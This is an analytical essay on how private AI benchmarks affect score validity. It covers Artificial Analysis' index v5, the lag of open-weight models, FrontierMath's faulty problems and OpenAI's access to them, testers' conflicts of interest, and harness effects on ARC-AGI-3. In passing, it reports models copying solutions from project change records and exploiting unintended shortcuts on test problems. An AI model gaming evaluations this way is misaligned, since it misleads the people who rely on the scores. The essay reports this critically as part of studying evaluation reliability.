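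In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved much of its combined score, the Intelligence Index, to private tests. Private questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of the weight for the first time, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. IT之家 concludes that the change removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions.

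The nine tests and their weights come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Questions or answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several simulated weeks | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 15% | Yes |
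| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing tasks | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General computing tasks | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |

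In the scores that IT之家 reports, the open-weight models trail by some of the widest margins on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. This doesn't fit well with the idea that secrecy exposed gaming, because the open-weight models should then trail mainly on the private tests. On HLE-Diamond, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, scored 68. The test has a weight of 10 per cent, so it accounts for 3.1 points of the 12-point gap, as much as the whole gap on the old index.

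On Terminal-Bench-Science, a public test, Kimi scored 34 per cent and the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore scored at most 63 per cent, so this test adds at most 4.4 points to its lead over Kimi. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public, and this narrows that lead.

Private tests don't consistently favour closed models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the AI coding company Cognition, as private. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 28 per cent on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 25.2. The test has only 132 tasks, so gaps this small are well within sampling error and don't show that DeepSeek's model is better. The models also ran at different settings, DeepSeek's at "max" effort and Google's at "high". Still, DeepSeek's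 model kept pace with the other two, whereas a model that owed its reputation to public questions would be expected to fall well behind on this test.

A defender of the gaming explanation could reply that HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are public but new, so developers had little time to tune their models to them, compared with years for the older tests. This is plausible for Terminal-Bench-Science, which was still at version 0.1, but less convincing for HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which has been public since 2025. If the reply is right, replacing old tests with new ones exposed the gaming, and a new public test would have been enough for a while.

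In version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis changed much more than the secrecy of its tests. IT之家 notes that the new version also gives far more weight to work by agents. A model scores zero on a FrontierCode task if its change fails any check that would stop a maintainer from accepting it, even if the program runs, so a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in score. The old index was already partly private. Version 4.3 included Terminal-Bench 4.0 as well as AutomationBench-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis had introduced with a private test set.

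Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering, and comparing one model's scores across these effort settings gives a rough idea of how much the new index widens score gaps. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's settings grew from 20 points on the old index to 29 on the new one, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled to 20 points. A model has the same training data at every setting, so different exposure to test questions can't explain these gaps. If a 3-point gap widened by the same factors, it would become 4 to 6 points.

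This leaves about half of the 12 points to be explained by other causes, including gaming, but the calculation is rough. A model that has memorized an answer needs little reasoning to produce it, so contamination may have narrowed the gaps between effort settings on the old public tests. A new index also may not widen the gap between two models by the same factor as the gap between two settings of one model.

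The 12-point gap also depends on which model counts as open. It compares Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, but Kimi's developer had not yet released the full weights, which it had promised by 4 November. The best models with weights already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind Claude. IT之家 doesn't name the open-weight model used for the earlier 3-point gap, so part of the widening may come from comparing different models.

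Artificial Analysis could test the gaming explanation more directly with AutomationBench, which has both public tasks and 657 private ones that count toward the index. If open-weight models' scores fell more than closed models' scores from the public tasks to the private ones, under the same scoring rules, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to a change in subject or format.

### How far open-weight models lag

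Older tests show a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which it counts as private. For each benchmark, it measures how many months after a closed model first reaches a given score, such as 45 per cent, an open-weight model reaches it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

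Using about 110 such measurements, the post estimates that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and had since grown on both kinds of test. The post attributes the larger gap on private benchmarks to open-weight developers filtering test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, training more with the tests in mind, or both.

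Measuring the lag in months is better than measuring it in points for this comparison, because months don't depend on how widely each benchmark spreads its scores. But the public and private benchmarks are still different tests. All three benchmarks in the post's "reasoning" category, where the lag was clearly the largest, are private. Open-weight models may lag there because they are worse at that kind of reasoning or because they had no chance to see the questions, and we can't tell which from these data.

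Independent testers also run nearly all of the private tests, because developers can't report scores on tests they don't have. Many public scores come from developers or outside submissions, and the settings vary. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the scores of open-weight models are largely self-reported, while the official leaderboard uses one harness. If developers choose settings that raise their models' scores, the lag on public tests will look shorter even if nobody has trained on the questions. Three of the public benchmarks avoid this problem because Epoch AI ran every model itself, so it would be useful to know the lag on those alone.

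Keeping questions secret can also affect the scores. Testers who don't want to send private questions to a Chinese developer often run its model through another company that promises not to keep them. Such companies sometimes serve a slightly worse version of the model by mistake, for example because of a software bug. The people who run WeirdML, one of the eight private benchmarks, use such companies themselves and acknowledge in their post that this could exaggerate the lag, mostly on private tests, where testers have a reason to avoid the original developer.

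Some private tests may also have favoured closed models. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, and ARC Prize sends its semi-private puzzles through companies' APIs. If closed models gained from this, they reached each threshold earlier than they otherwise would have, and open-weight models are not as far behind as they seem.

Like gaming, all of these effects would make the lag longer on private tests than on public ones. It would be surprising if together they explained the whole difference, since the private lag is nearly twice the public one, but the post gives no way to estimate their size. The post has much stronger evidence that the lag is longer on private tests than it has for what causes the difference.

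### Whether private tests last longer

Secrecy could also keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most taken from the reports developers publish with their models. They found high or very high saturation in 29, and no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks.

Their saturation index compares the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, on a test with n questions:

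S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score and falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows. A benchmark counts as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, which requires a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The formula divides by √n instead of n, which the usual standard error would use. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop the size of a test from dominating the result, but it makes the error much larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. The formula counts the 500 problems as about 22, which gives an index of 0.92, or very high saturation. Dividing by 500 would give an index of 0.14, in the study's "low" band, even though the best model had only four problems left to solve.

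The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench, which adds new questions regularly to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79 per cent on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from true saturation, because the remaining questions might still separate better models. Their count of 29 can include both stagnant and saturated benchmarks.

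The comparison of public and private benchmarks is the weakest part of the study, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private (an earlier version counted 8). If two of the four were saturated, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15 to 85 per cent. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, a sample this small would probably not reveal it. The abstract's claim that hiding test data has "no protective effect" is too strong for four cases.

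The four are unlikely to be typical either. A benchmark could enter the study from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them and had an up-to-date leaderboard with several models. These rules favour the private tests that developers watch most closely and exclude those that a government or company runs quietly for its own use.

The formula is also more likely to classify small tests as saturated, and private tests tend to be small. With scores around 50 per cent, it would classify a 43-question test as saturated even if the top five models were spread over 16 points. On a 1,000-question test, the limit would be 7.5 points. The formula therefore accounts for part of the link that the study found between larger tests and less saturation.

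The study's other main predictor was age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for any fixed test, whether or not they can see the questions. This agrees with what is known about learning from repeated scores, but the study doesn't test the explanation, and older benchmarks would also be more saturated if models were simply getting better.

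For a forecaster, the more serious problem is that a saturation index does not measure whether scores are inflated. Suppose the top five models can solve between 60 and 64 per cent of the questions on each of two 1,000-question tests. The private test's scores are accurate, but contamination has added 15 points to every model's score on the public test, so those scores run from 75 to 79 per cent. The saturation index is nearly the same for both tests, at 0.90 for the private one and 0.87 for the public one, even though the public scores overstate the models' ability by 15 points.

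Models may saturate a private test because they have mastered the skill it measures, and a public test at the same time because they have memorised the answers. In both cases, the leaderboard could show the top five models all scoring 98 per cent. To tell mastery from memorisation, a tester would need new questions of the same difficulty, as Scale AI had for GSM8K.

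## What secrecy hides: faulty questions, privileged access and conflicts of interest

The third premise is that scores on withheld questions stay valid and comparable. Secrecy can keep a score free of contamination, but errors in the answer key still make the score wrong, and outsiders can't check questions they can't see. FrontierMath, one of the most closely watched private tests, had been in use for 19 months when its maker, Epoch AI, released a version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Secrecy had also hidden that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions, even though the test was ranking its models.

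### Faulty questions in public tests

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty and contaminated tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the public set. The most common problem it reported was that the tests barely checked the feature the model had to build. One task was to let users register on a website without an email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time. Another task's tests came from a version of the software in which the "is not one of" operator wrongly behaved like "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

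OpenAI reached a similar verdict in July. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of all 731. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI put the rate at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number may be higher.

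The faults distort scores in both directions. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, and some instructions are vague or misleading, so good solutions fail. Other tests are so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged leniency to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9 per cent of the tasks sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. About 69 tasks were broken mainly because they were too lenient, so the model probably passed some of the other broken ones by guessing, remembering or looking up what the original programmers had done. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already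 dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Outsiders have also checked Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are mostly public. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Nobody outside Scale AI and its partners can review the 276 private tasks in SWE-bench Pro in this way.

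### Errors in FrontierMath

The original FrontierMath had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI published twelve as samples. A model submits a short program that returns its final answer, usually a number or a formula, and the tester's software compares that answer with the answer key.

Epoch AI long thought that errors in FrontierMath were rare. When it published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed 10 per cent to be conservative. In January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grading software and the other in the problem statement, and correcting them raised the scores of five OpenAI models.

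A wider review followed, this time with help from AI models. In May, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would examine the results. Version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

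Errors of this kind mostly lower scores. If a fraction e of the problems have keys that no correct answer can match, a model that can solve a share a of such problems will score about

(1 − e) × a

If 42 per cent of a benchmark's problems are faulty and impossible to get right, a model that can solve 80 per cent of the sound ones scores 46 per cent, and a perfect model scores 58. A forecaster who watched scores level off below 60 might conclude that AI had stopped improving at mathematics. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3. If all 128 faulty problems in those tiers were impossible to get right, it had solved about 87 per cent of the sound ones. Some of the errors were probably less serious. In one public sample problem, the statement contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the problem as misstated.

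Epoch AI's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that all scores rose after the correction while the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. The size of the rise is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws on several leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4 and 72.5 per cent on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrections. Those scores correspond to 17 of the 48 private problems before and 29 or 30 of 41 after. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections could explain the whole gain only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved practically all of them afterwards. Luck or different settings probably contributed.

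The stable rankings mean that outsiders could miss serious faults in a private test. Someone who can't read the test can still compare its scores with those of similar tests, but faults that affect all models about equally hardly change the ranking. FrontierMath would therefore have passed this check with 42 per cent of its problems faulty.

The 42 and 30 per cent figures don't show that private tests contain more errors than public ones, because the two reviews used different standards and a wrong answer in research mathematics is much harder to spot than a missing email test. Publishing FrontierMath might not have exposed its errors much sooner, since few people can check such problems and AI models have only recently become good enough to help. But anyone with a free day could audit SWE-bench Pro, while FrontierMath's users had to wait for Epoch AI to investigate its own work and publish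 an embarrassing result. Other owners of private tests may never have looked for similar errors, or may have found them and corrected them quietly.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that their contract required OpenAI's permission before any public disclosure. It had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2 per cent. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but didn't explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and had access to most of the solutions.

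The news upset some of the mathematicians who had written the problems. They had promised to keep their work secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open with them. The contract didn't prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only some of them.

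OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally. It also said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders have no evidence that it broke its word, but they cannot check. Even without training on the problems, a company that holds them can use them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's competitors had only the twelve public samples.

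In response, Epoch AI promised a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though OpenAI would still own the problems and see the questions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper hold-out test uses problems nobody at OpenAI has seen in advance. His objection is strong, because a company with capable models and mathematicians on its staff can work out many of the solutions itself. For the later Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions of 20 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact numbers for version 1.

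| Part of the private set | Problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

If OpenAI's models benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems OpenAI has. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. The standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but the comparison could also easily miss a real advantage of 10 points.

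On Tier 4, the gap was reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it had never seen. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 18 and 50 per cent, from which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is no evidence of overfitting. This is true, but it doesn't rule overfitting out. The simplest explanation for such large gaps is that the held-out problems were easier or, because these tests predate the correction, contained fewer errors. Either difference could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI had. A better check would be to compare OpenAI's gap with the gaps for models from Anthropic and Google, which had access to neither group. If OpenAI's models did relatively better than theirs on the problems OpenAI had, access would be the likely reason.

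Epoch AI has since become more open about its funding. It disclosed that xAI had paid for the testing of Grok 4 and provided computing credits, and said it would have published the results regardless. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI offers the checking programs to anyone for a fee and promises that no company will have exclusive access.

### Testers who also sell training data

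Some companies that run private tests also sell training data to the developers they rank. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale AI while it was ranking their models on SEAL. Such a company could choose questions that suit its customers. Bansal and Maini argue that the company may favour its customers even if everybody acts in good faith. The staff who write training examples may write similar questions for the test, and the people who judge a model's answers may prefer the style they taught it.

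The researchers simulated this last effect with two imaginary companies. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of the first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the second, because the two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The two copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every query.

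| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 Elo points ahead with one judge and 81 points behind with the other. That 88-point difference is much too large to be chance, and it is enough to move a model many places on a crowded leaderboard.

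It is less clear which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges evaluate. But both figures come from the same 93 votes, divided by different totals. Perhaps Claude's answers made better training data and Claude judged the results fairly, while GPT-4o favoured the copy trained on its own answers, or perhaps GPT-4o was fair and Claude was not. Only a third judge with no connection to either copy could settle this.

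The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen at a real company, because a single model's judgments are more consistent than those of a staff whose members disagree. Bansal and Maini also note that they see no such effect in the SEAL rankings, so they have demonstrated a risk rather than an existing bias.

A company in Scale AI's position could reply most convincingly that many tests have fixed answers or run the model's code, which leaves no room for a judge's taste. But fixed answers don't stop a model from benefiting from similar questions in its training data, which raised Olmo 3's scores on problems it had never practised. The company could also argue that its customers compete with one another, so it would lose business if it were caught favouring one of them, but this doesn't protect a developer who isn't a customer. Finally, it could keep its testing staff apart from those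 who produce training data, much as banks separate departments whose interests conflict, though outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

Like other sources of inflated scores, an advantage for the tester's customers distorts a trend mainly if it changes. If more of the leading developers became customers over time, some of the apparent progress would come from that advantage.

### When the design is secret too

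Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability the test claims to measure. Outsiders can judge it only if they know what the tester meant to measure and how. Truong and colleagues give the example of a "general intelligence" test that consists mostly of programming or factual recall. Outsiders can't discover this mismatch if only the test's name and scores are public. When two private coding tests rank the same models differently, outsiders also can't tell whether the tests measure different skills or one of them is faulty.

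Publishing a benchmark's design helps, but some flaws are visible only in the questions. FrontierMath is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, and Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its limits on computing and much of its code. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Another contributor, Jay Pantone, found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Their answers were correct but were weaker evidence of reasoning than the score implied. A third contributor wrote in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess.

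Epoch AI learned about several of these shortcuts by showing models' solutions to the people who wrote the problems. A tester who keeps everything secret can do the same, but readers will learn about any shortcuts only if the tester discloses them.

### Ways to check a secret test

Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design and withholding its content, which would let outsiders see what the test is for. This would not have caught most of FrontierMath's errors, because they were in the problems and answer keys. It would mainly help outsiders spot tests that measure the wrong thing.

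Published sample questions reveal more. If 42 per cent of a test's questions are faulty and the tester publishes twelve at random, the chance that all twelve are sound is about 1 in 700, so a careful review should find a faulty one. But a tester who picks the samples by hand will naturally choose good ones and check them twice. Drawing the samples by public lottery would solve this problem.

Outside auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement could check a small random sample without publishing anything. If they checked 50 problems and found 21 faulty, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of faulty problems in the whole test would be 29 to 56 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to stop people from trusting the scores. Expertise is the expensive part, since Tier 4 problems can occupy a professional mathematician for weeks. Auditors may also leak the questions, although secure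 hardware could reduce this risk. If the tester chooses and pays the auditors, they have a conflict of interest too. Bansal and Maini recommend that testers publish a statement of their financial ties to developers. This costs almost nothing, and readers would have known in November 2024 who was paying for FrontierMath if its testers had done it.

Testers can also publish questions after retiring them, so that outsiders can find errors in old scores and judge whether the test measured what its maker claimed. Developers will train on the retired questions, which may help their models answer the remaining ones if the two sets are similar. Publication also comes too late for anyone who relied on the scores while the test was in use.

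None of these checks would show whether a tester had quietly swapped questions after seeing the scores, but a published list of hashes would. Before testing any model, the tester attaches a long random string to each question and its answer, calculates a hash of each, as an enclave does for its software, and publishes the hashes. Nobody can work out the questions from the hashes, and the random strings prevent anyone from confirming a guess. If the tester later publishes a question with its answer and string, or shows them to an auditor, anyone who has them can recalculate the hash and confirm that the question was in the test from the start. Correcting a question changes its hash, so the tester has to announce the correction. FrontierMath's faulty problems would also have produced valid hashes, so a valid hash is no evidence that a question is any good.

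A benchmark's owner can block most of these remedies. Epoch AI cannot share the commissioned FrontierMath problems with others without OpenAI's written permission, so an independent audit, a larger sample or the release of retired problems would need the consent of a company whose models the test ranks. Epoch AI could probably publish a fingerprint of the problems without that permission.

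## Comparing private scores across models, testers and years

Two scores from a sound, uncontaminated test may still not be comparable. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses, and it scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other. How much a tester has to hold constant depends on what a forecaster wants to compare.

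| Comparison | What has to stay the same | What only the holder of a private test can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Two models today | Questions, scoring, harness, limits on time and spending | Runs of both models under the same conditions, with results for each question |
| One model at two testers | All of the above, plus the model's settings and the company that runs it | The questions, or at least the exact harness and a public sample to try it on |
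| Models released years apart | All of the above, for the whole period | New runs of the old models each time the test changes |

Anyone can check a comparison on a public test by running the models again, but on a private test outsiders have to rely on the runs the holder chose to make, because only the holder has the questions. Having results for each question, rather than only overall scores, makes the comparison more precise, which matters on small tests.

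### Two models on one test

ARC Prize scores ARC-AGI-3 by comparing how many actions a model and a typical human player need to finish each level. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself as it plays. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and summarises a long history instead of losing the oldest part (called compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each reasoning effort setting.

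| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort with its memory intact than at maximum effort without it. The harness also determines what the test can show about effort. Across effort settings, scores span 45 points on the Standard harness but 3 on the Provider Adapter, where every setting is close to the ceiling.

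Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had printed the comparison too. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the 99.9 per cent without naming the harness. The finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels also comes from the Provider Adapter.

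OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while producing a sixth as much output. A developer has an interest in such a result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a larger effect. A fully secret test would have shown OpenAI only a low score, but ARC Prize publishes its harness, its game logs and 25 demonstration games, which allowed OpenAI to find the cause.

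ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every company's model, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models are trained with their reasoning retained and that customers use them that way, so the Standard harness tests them in a setup nobody would use. I find OpenAI's argument persuasive for measuring what a model can do, but weaker for ranking companies, because each company designs its own memory features and a lead may come from those. ARC Prize now reports both scores, so forecasters can follow either series. They can't convert one into the other, because switching harnesses added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 81 at low effort.

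ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. Astra wrote a pathfinder for a maze game with guards, then added programs for combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize warns that these results measure the model and its tools together, and that the human players had no such tools.

### One model at two testers

Epoch AI has measured how much a score depends on who runs the test, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs use different prompt wording and different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. One sets it to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1.

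The harness matters more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The best score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, so a forecaster comparing two testers' results could have mistaken the effect of a different harness for a year's progress.

The largest differences came from the companies that run open-weight models for customers. GLM-4.6 scored about 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond through some of these companies and below 40 per cent through others. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or passed on the wrong settings. Epoch AI found that providers tended to serve new models worse than established ones, so these errors are most likely just after a release, when people most want a score.

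Testers also drop questions. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. A model that solved 70 per cent of those 477 might have scored from 67 to 71 per cent on all 500. Another tester can run the missing tasks if the test is public.

A private test usually has only one tester, so nobody finds out how much its score depends on that tester's choices. The tester could reduce this problem by publishing the full harness and a few sample questions. If someone else then got the same result on the samples with the same model, the private score would be more credible, though the samples might be too few to reveal a difference of several points.

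### What breaks a series

To compare models released years apart, a tester has to keep everything constant for years, and few manage it for even one.

Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath Tier 4 interrupted a closely watched series of scores. On the original problems, the best score was about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025 and later reached 48 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (40 of the 41 private problems) on the corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

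The last step could be a gain of anywhere from about 18 to 50 points. The earlier system's score of 48 per cent means it solved 23 of the original 48 private problems. Epoch AI later corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed 7. If all 19 were private and impossible to get right, the earlier system had solved 23 of 29 sound problems, or 79 per cent, and Astra's lead was about 18 points. If the faults did not lower the earlier system's score, Astra's lead was the full 50. At the start of the series, the same correction would only raise 5 per cent to about 8. Faulty questions could therefore have distorted the shape of the curve as well as its height. Epoch AI could settle the matter by running the earlier system on the corrected problems, but outsiders can't.

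When publishers change the tests in an index, they deliberately give up comparability with earlier scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 61, 55 and 53 on successive versions of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Version 4.2, in September 2026, gave a quarter of the weight to two new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and more private test sets to prevent gaming. Version 4.3 replaced two tests worth 15 per cent of the weight. If nothing else had changed, the 2-point fall would mean that Astra scored about 13 points lower on the replacements than on the originals.

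The previous month's leader, Claude Opus 5, had an index of 63, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it launched version 4.1.1. A plot of the headline numbers would have shown the top score falling from 63 to 53 in a month. Subtracting a fixed amount from the older scores wouldn't fix the series, because models lose different amounts when the tests change. Version 5, for example, widened the gap between open-weight and closed models.

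According to Artificial Analysis's published version history, every test in version 4.0, launched in January 2026, had been changed or removed by version 5.0 that October. The graders change too, because many of the answers are marked by language models, which their owners later withdraw. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis had to replace it as a grader by the following June.

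Scores from an unchanged test can become harder to compare over time if the test ranks models against one another. For AA-Briefcase, judges compare two models' work on the same business task, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings. It freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. This keeps old scores stable, but models added months apart were rated against different sets of models. The effect on the index is modest, since a difference of 100 Elo points changes the index by 0.75 points.

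Withdrawing a model does more damage when it is one of the models being tested. A tester can save a copy of an open-weight model and run it again in ten years, but once a company switches off a closed model, testers can never run a new or corrected test on it. Testers also don't rerun many old models that are still available, because testing is expensive. Astra's twelve runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $359,000 in total. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because only the newest models had been re-scored on version 5, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, lists models without a version 5 total as "N/A" even if they had a score on the previous version.

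Selective testing also leaves gaps among the top models. ARC Prize didn't test Claude Fable 5 while Anthropic insisted on storing the prompts. When a tester skips the strongest new model, the record score stays flat, then jumps with the next model by an amount that includes the skipped model's gains. A forecaster who didn't know about the gap might see a stall followed by an acceleration.

### Linking tests through shared models

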